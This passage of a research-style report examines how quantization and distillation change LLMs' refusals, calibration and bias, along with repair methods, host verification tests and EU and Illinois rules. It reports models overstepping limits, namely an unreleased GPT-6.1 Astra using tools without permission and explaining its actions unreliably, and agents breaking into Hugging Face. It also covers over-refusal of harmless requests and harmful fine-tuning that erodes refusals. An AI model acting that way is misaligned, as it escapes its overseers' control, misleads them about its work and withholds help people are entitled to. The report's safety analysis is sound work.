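where y is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, λ sets the weight of the safety term, and the hats mark quantized values. On harmless prompts only the first term counts, and it keeps the layer's output close to what it was. On harmful prompts only the second counts. It is 3.05 if the classifier's value is −3, 0.69 at 0 and 0.05 at +3, so it pushes the activity towards the side that the chat model once associated with harm.

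The next table shows models that the team had fine-tuned on general instructions, a tenth of which were harmful. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful replies, followed by accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Model | After fine-tuning | After Q-realign at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.2, 48.3 | 8.7, 47.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1, 68.8 | 4.0, 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4, 74.3 | 5.8, 72.8 |

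The repair was somewhat weaker at lower precision. With 4-bit weights, Llama gave harmful replies to 13.6% of requests and its accuracy fell to 45.4%. When the team also rounded the activations to 4 bits, harmful replies fell to 2.9%, but accuracy fell to 28.4%. Tan and colleagues rightly don't count the drop in harmful replies as a success, because the model had become incoherent.

### Costs and unfamiliar prompts

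All three repairs are cheap compared with training a model.

| Repair | Training or calibration data | Computing for a 7B model | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-resafe | Harmless conversations | 1.2 GPU-hours | MT-Bench 7.1, compared with 6.65 for the original |
| Contrastive alignment loss | 128 passages of encyclopaedia text | 26 minutes, 4 more than the quantizer it extends | Between −1.1 and +0.2 points on eleven tasks |
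| Q-realign | 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, plus 1,000 for the classifiers | About 40 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer chip | Between −0.5 and −2.3 points on MMLU |

It is unclear how much data Q-resafe needs, because Chen and colleagues describe their harmless set as ten conversations in one place and name a much larger collection, UltraChat-200k, in another. Their method and Q-realign also require the model as it was before it was damaged, and the contrastive loss requires the pretrained version as well. Developers of open models often publish both versions, but customers of closed services have neither.

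There is some evidence that the repairs work on unfamiliar prompts. Q-resafe used harmless conversations and still reduced compliance with AdvBench's harmful requests to 1.8%. Tan and colleagues used harmful prompts from BeaverTails for their repair and tested it on AdvBench. The contrastive loss had the largest difference between its repair data, which was encyclopaedia text, and its test, which was safety questions. This may be why two of its three gains were so small. Wee and colleagues sent actual harmful requests to only one of these models, Qwen2-7B, and it also resisted them better than copies made with other quantization methods.

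Other results from Q-resafe are less convincing because the training and test prompts overlap. Chen and colleagues damaged some models by training them on up to 100 harmful examples from AdvBench, repaired them using the same kind of data, and tested them on AdvBench. Attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time after the repair, compared with 93.8% for LLM-QAT. The team also tested a prompt with an order to obey absolutely, but the repair data included ten examples in that style.

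None of the three teams tested a broad set of jailbreaks or measured over-refusal. Both gaps matter because the contrastive loss can reward a copy for refusing more than the original, and Q-realign pushes whatever features its harmful examples share away from compliance. A harmless question about killing a computer process might share enough of those features to trigger a refusal. WildJailbreak, which Kaya used, contains harmful and harmless requests in the same jailbreak style, so running it on the original and repaired models would test for both problems.

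## What buyers compare and who tests the copy they use

A repair helps only if someone applies it, and a host has little reason to pay for one if its customers can't tell a repaired copy from an unrepaired one. The argument that the market will let safety slip has four steps:

1. Buyers choose a model by its price and its benchmark score.
2. Compression lowers the price and keeps most of the score.
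3. Neither number depends on whether the model refuses harmful requests or knows when it is unsure.
4. Nothing in the buyers' choice therefore protects refusal or calibration.

Good 4-bit copies keep most of their score, though heavily pruned ones don't. The claims about what buyers compare and what scores contain need separate evidence. Even if every step is right, it follows only that buyers don't protect refusal, which is a weaker claim than saying refusal will decline.

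### Properties that buyers ignore and properties that cost money

When buyers ignore a property, it can get better or worse from one copy of a model to the next. It gets steadily worse only if the seller gains something by letting it decline, such as a lower cost or a better score.

Suppose a host makes ten 4-bit builds of one model and sells the one with the best benchmark score. If scores and refusals both follow bell curves across builds, the expected change in the chosen build's refusal rate is

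μ + 1.54 · ρ · σ

where μ is the average change in refusals across builds of this kind, σ is how widely the change varies, and ρ is the correlation between a build's refusals and its score. The best of ten draws from a bell curve lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average. Kaya's randomly disturbed versions of Llama varied by about 5 points, so take σ = 5 and μ = 0:

| Correlation between refusals and score | Expected change in the chosen build |
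|---|---|
| +0.3 | +2.3 points |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −2.3 points |

With no correlation, choosing by score does no harm on average, but about a third of the chosen builds would still differ from the original by more than 5 points in either direction.

The compression experiments mostly resemble the case with no correlation. Von Rad and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.04 between retained performance and retained safety, and in Kadadekar's audit the sign of the correlation varied from model to model. But choosing builds by score doesn't undo an average loss of safety either. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* reports that 4-bit rounding lowers small models' refusals by 3.6 points on average. If so, the highest-scoring builds will have lost about that much too.

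Refusals can also cost a seller money. In *QuantiBias*, a study of quantized models, the uncompressed Qwen3.6-27B declined about a third of a set of harmless requests that sound alarming. A nurse asking about overdoses or a security engineer asking about malware would often meet such refusals, and might never send a request that the model ought to refuse. To that buyer, a copy that refuses fewer requests of every kind looks like an improvement. When a model helps a poisoner, the harm falls mostly on people who aren't its customers. The market could therefore push refusals down rather than leave them to chance, although how many buyers choose this way is unknown.

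### What a leading index measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models by quality and price, combines nine tests into a widely used score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the weights for version 5.0.1:

| Category | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
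| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

None of the nine tests includes harmful requests or jailbreaks. A copy that no longer refused anything but kept its abilities would get the same score as the original. The index may even slightly penalize refusals, because a proprietary model can lose points if every service that offers it blocks a question. Artificial Analysis considers that effect immaterial.

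The index rewards one use of calibration, which is declining questions that the model would get wrong. AA-Omniscience, one of the index's tests, asks 3,000 open questions, and a third of its weight depends on how rarely the model hallucinates. That third makes up 5% of the index, so cutting the hallucination rate from 60% to 40% adds one point, as much as answering 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly. The claim that calibration doesn't affect the score is therefore out of date for this index, though the reward is small.

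Another 5% comes from AutomationBench-AA, in which a model works as an agent in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and other business software. Each of its 657 tasks has goals and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. Breaking any guardrail reduces the task's score to zero. This tests safety, but it covers damage to the customer's own work and not whether the model would help a criminal.

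Whether buyers follow such scores is harder to establish. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* treats benchmarks as a tool for enterprises deciding which system to deploy. According to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, users often prioritize low latency and cost when choosing a host and may overlook differences in accuracy. Neither source surveyed buyers, and Moonshot has an interest in steering customers away from cheaper hosts.

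Buyers may also consider more than price and score. Large companies can try a model on their own work before they buy, and some will pay extra for a developer they trust. A survey asking purchasing staff which tests they had run, and on which copy, would be better evidence than any of this. For now, the first step of the argument is plausible but poorly supported.

### One model name, many hosts

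The argument is strongest for open models, because the developer publishes the weights and any host can sell access under the same name. Hosts compete on price and speed, and quantization improves both. Some hosts disclose it in the product name, with labels such as "Turbo", "FP8" (8 bits per weight) or "Fast". Others may compress a model without telling anyone.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how a customer could find out. The customer sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, and compares the two sets of replies with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

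MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

where k scores how similar two texts are, x and x′ are replies from the host, and y and y′ are replies from the trusted copy. If replies from the same source have an average similarity of 0.6 and replies from different sources also average 0.6, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0. If the replies from different sources average only 0.5, it is 0.2. A statistical test then shows whether chance could have produced a difference of that size.

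The test detected a typical distortion 77.4% of the time with an average of ten samples per prompt. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (access points that customers' software can call) for four Llama models, and 11 served something different from the weights Meta had released. The models and the hosts' software have since changed, so that result is out of date. It also doesn't show why the 11 differed. A host might have quantized the model, fine-tuned it or added a watermark, and a model with a different distribution of replies isn't necessarily less safe.

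Moonshot began checking hosts of its own models because customers blamed the model for the hosts' mistakes. The verifier's November 2025 results for Kimi K2 Thinking compare how often each service ended a reply by calling a software tool. Moonshot's standard service did so 1,958 times and its faster one 1,984 times, while the host Fireworks did so 1,703 times, 13% less often than the standard service. All of Fireworks' calls were in the correct format, so a check of format alone would have missed this difference.

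Precision may have little to do with that gap. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* describes the model as natively 4-bit, so the developer's own version is already quantized. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports an attempt to reproduce Moonshot's near-perfect tool calls in the serving program vLLM. It advises using versions of Kimi K2 with a corrected chat template. Distillation experiments by Budathoki and colleagues showed that the chat template also affects refusals, so a host can alter a model's safety without changing its weights.

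Moonshot released a broader set of checks with Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the odd scores reported by users came from wrong sampling settings, which the company then enforced in its own service. After that it still found a stark difference between a third-party service and its own on one benchmark, and tests of more hosts showed that such differences were widespread. The new verifier has six parts:

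- a check that the host applies the required sampling settings
- OCRBench, a quick test of reading text in images
- MMMU Pro, for other visual input
- AIME 2025, competition mathematics with very long answers
- a test of when and how the model calls tools
- SWE-Bench, a test of agents that write code

Moonshot chose the mathematics test partly because long answers reveal quantization damage that short benchmarks miss. The test needs 32 answers to each of 30 problems, with up to 98,304 tokens per answer, and the whole run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. None of the six parts measures refusals, although a few hundred harmful requests with short replies would add very little to the running time.

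An independent benchmark from May 2026 comes closer to checking for every kind of change. *Token Arena* (2026) sends 1,024 fixed prompts to a host and to the developer's own service and compares the probabilities each assigns to the next token. Its fidelity score is

F = 100 · (1 − KL_sym / Z)

where KL_sym is the Kullback–Leibler divergence taken in both directions and Z is a constant fitted on separate data. A host with a score of at least 99.5 counts as faithful, one between 95 and 99.5 as drifted, and one below 95 as quantized or modified. Hosts that disclose quantization in the product name incur no penalty.

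Publishing such a score gives hosts a reason not to swap models quietly, a reason they don't get from buyers who compare only price and quality. But a high score doesn't guarantee that refusals are intact, since Kaya found that they can shift while average likelihood hardly changes. Whether *Token Arena* would catch such a shift depends on how many of its 1,024 prompts the model is close to refusing. The score also measures how far a host's model is from the one the developer serves today, which may itself be a compressed copy.

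Customers of closed models have no published weights to use in either comparison. They can only compare a service's current replies with its earlier ones, and they depend on the developer to test the copy it serves.

### When the developer chooses

Developers also select among models before buyers see them. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks in internal tests but worse at staying within users' limits. It could pursue tasks or use outside tools without permission, and it explained what it had done less reliably. A buyer going by benchmark scores would have wanted this model.

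One day later OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists it at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price. The table gives failure rates, in percent, from OpenAI's own stress tests.

| Model | Unsafe actions when using a computer | Attempts to get around a warning |
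|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, the previous version | 17.4 | 64.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 | 23.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4 | 17.4 |

The new Sol is more capable and much safer than the old one, the opposite of what we would expect if low prices made models less safe. It is still somewhat less safe than the model that costs five times as much.

This is good evidence against the idea that nobody selects for safety, but it covers only some kinds of safety. An agent that ignores limits can delete a customer's files or send e-mails that nobody approved, so paying customers have their own reasons to want this fixed. OpenAI was also under public pressure after its agents broke into the platform Hugging Face in July. Customers don't benefit in the same way when a model refuses to help a stranger poison someone, and these stress tests didn't measure such refusals. The comparison is also between separate models,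 so it can't show what happens when a company compresses one of them.

OpenAI can at least test the version it serves. Other people begin to copy an open model on the day it is released, and from then on its developer can't ensure that its tests cover the versions being served.

### Stereotypes in quantized models

Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, argues that the usual safety tests would miss unprompted stereotyping even if someone ran them on every copy. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), an article for Tech Policy Press, he writes that quantized models pass the standard checks but bring up stereotypes in about a quarter of their answers to open-ended questions.

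The figures, all percentages, come from *QuantiBias*, Ferrara's own study. Its main model is Qwen3.6-27B, tested in its original form and in several quantized builds. The open questions come in eight languages and touch on 13 social categories. In one, a user asks how to deal with "drama" from a partner who recently came out as queer. Another comes from a landlord whose late payers include both students and middle-aged people. Two LLM judges decided whether each answer endorsed a stereotype: Claude Sonnet 5, from a different developer, and Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of the tested model.

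| Measure | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Harmless requests declined | 33.2 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| Correct on multiple-choice bias questions | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| Stereotyped answers, judged by Claude | not tested | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| Stereotyped answers, judged by Qwen | not tested | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

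This larger model kept almost all of its refusals at about one bit per weight, while Kadadekar's small models lost many of theirs in several 4-bit builds. The requests were plainly harmful, though, and a model that refuses 98% of them probably does so by a wide margin.

The table also shows the study's main weakness, which is that Ferrara didn't put the open questions to the 16-bit original, so the original's rate of stereotyped answers is unknown. Both the article and the study describe quantized models as reaching users "measurably more biased", but these figures can't support that claim. They show that a quantized model can refuse harmful requests and pick unbiased options while still producing stereotypes in free text, and the original may well do the same.

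Ferrara also compared 8-bit and 2-bit copies of models from five other families, and Claude found stereotypes in 20 to 30% of each family's answers. No family showed a significant change between 8 and 2 bits, although with only 60 answers per build, a moderate change could have gone unnoticed. Since 8-bit copies usually behave much like their originals, the stereotypes probably come mainly from training.

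The best evidence that heavy quantization adds to the problem comes from a second test, CEB, which shares no questions with the first. When precision fell from 5.2 to 2.8 bits, the rate of biased continuations rose from 13.5% to 23.0% by Claude's labels and from 3.5% to 21.9% by Qwen's. With about 960 replies per build, chance can't explain either rise. But the 5.2-bit baseline is again a quantized copy, and 2.8 bits is well below the level most people use.

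In the first test, the choice of judge affected the measured stereotype rate more than the number of bits did. Claude flagged several times as many stereotypes as Qwen, and its rate stayed roughly flat as the number of bits changed. On a separate set of 160 answers, Claude and Google's Gemini agreed 85% of the time, while Qwen's labels were uncorrelated with either. Ferrara also had an independent judge rate the severity of 48 answers that Qwen had flagged from the 1-bit build. Ten contained no biased content, 33 stated at least a generalisation about a group, and none reached the highest severity level. One of the worst claimed, in Russian, that studies show that women have more developed emotional intelligence on average.

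Letting the model reason before answering roughly halved the rate on Qwen3.6-27B, according to Qwen's labels, but barely changed it on Gemma-4-31B. Ferrara concludes that a rule requiring one particular remedy would be unwise.

He asks instead that official evaluations name the precision and configuration of the copy they tested, include open-ended answers, and cover more than one language. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) supports the last request. It compared five quantization methods and found that responses to harmful instructions changed less in English than in other languages. On one test of stereotypes, however, responses changed more in English than in French, so testing in English doesn't always make a quantized model look better. The Artificial Analysis index is primarily in English and would miss most of these differences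 between languages.

The article's case for naming the precision rests on an error. Ferrara writes that labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14, but his study found that they overstate it. Builds sold as 4-bit or 2-bit stored 11 to 40% more bits than the label implied, because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. The figures 3 and 14 seem to be how many times smaller the builds are than the original (16 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 3 and 16 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 14). Asking for the precision is still sensible, because two builds with the same label can differ, and Kaya's results show that such differences can increase or decrease refusals.

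### Rules on modified models

European law treats a copy differently depending on who made it. The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a provider's own quantization or distillation as part of the life of the same model, so the provider's existing duties extend to the copy. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model poses what the act calls systemic risk, continuously assess and reduce that risk. The act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

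The guidelines call for more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. They don't specify whether releasing a quantized copy is such a decision, so a developer could plausibly rely on tests of the original model.

A host or hobbyist who quantizes someone else's model becomes its provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Quantization never comes close. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about

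6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Running 128 calibration passages of 2,048 tokens through the model takes about 4 × 10¹⁵. The threshold is more than 50 million times higher.

Even distillation usually stays below it. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. If a student's base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, one training pass over the samples takes about 0.03% of the original computing. Yet Meta's Llama lost most of its resistance to one kind of manipulation after DeepSeek trained it on these samples. The amount of computing is a poor proxy for a change in safety, because removing refusals takes so little of it.

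The Commission's one-third test is only indicative. Each case needs its own assessment, and a copy's loss of refusals could in principle count as a significant change in systemic risk. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But in its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and it limits most of the duties of those who do to the modification.

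Being small doesn't exempt a copy from the act. Its count of training operations includes those spent on the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), so it remains a general-purpose model if the original was one. However, the act exempts providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk from drawing up technical documentation, which would otherwise include test results. Many of the models that people quantize at home fall into this group, so a buyer may have no official evaluation of the original to compare with a copy.

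Illinois has gone furthest of any US state in requiring audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that large developers there need an independent audit every year, which neither California nor New York requires. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets the start at January 2028. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but requires audits only of those with annual revenue above $500 million.

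The 8-billion-weight model in the example above falls short of that threshold by a factor of more than 100. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above the threshold today, though it cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As open models pass it, the act's treatment of copies will matter more. The act defines a frontier developer as someone who trains such a model, so a host that only rounds another company's weights would probably have no duties.

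Under the act, a developer that compresses its own frontier model must publish a new transparency report if the copy is a "substantially modified version". The developer sets the criteria for that in its own safety framework. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act and assesses its internal controls, but doesn't have to send the model any prompts. A developer could define quantization as a minor change, follow that definition consistently and pass the audit without anyone testing the copy.

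The Illinois duties also cover only catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion in property. Help with a biological weapon could qualify, but help with fraud or a single poisoning would not, nor would stereotypes or overconfident answers.

Ferrara's proposal to name the tested configuration would cost developers almost nothing, and it would let buyers see when an evaluation covers a different copy from theirs. Hosts would still not have to test the copies they sell. Unless a contract or a public comparison such as *Token Arena* requires that test, buyers have to run it themselves, which they can do with the harmful and harmless prompt sets that researchers already publish.
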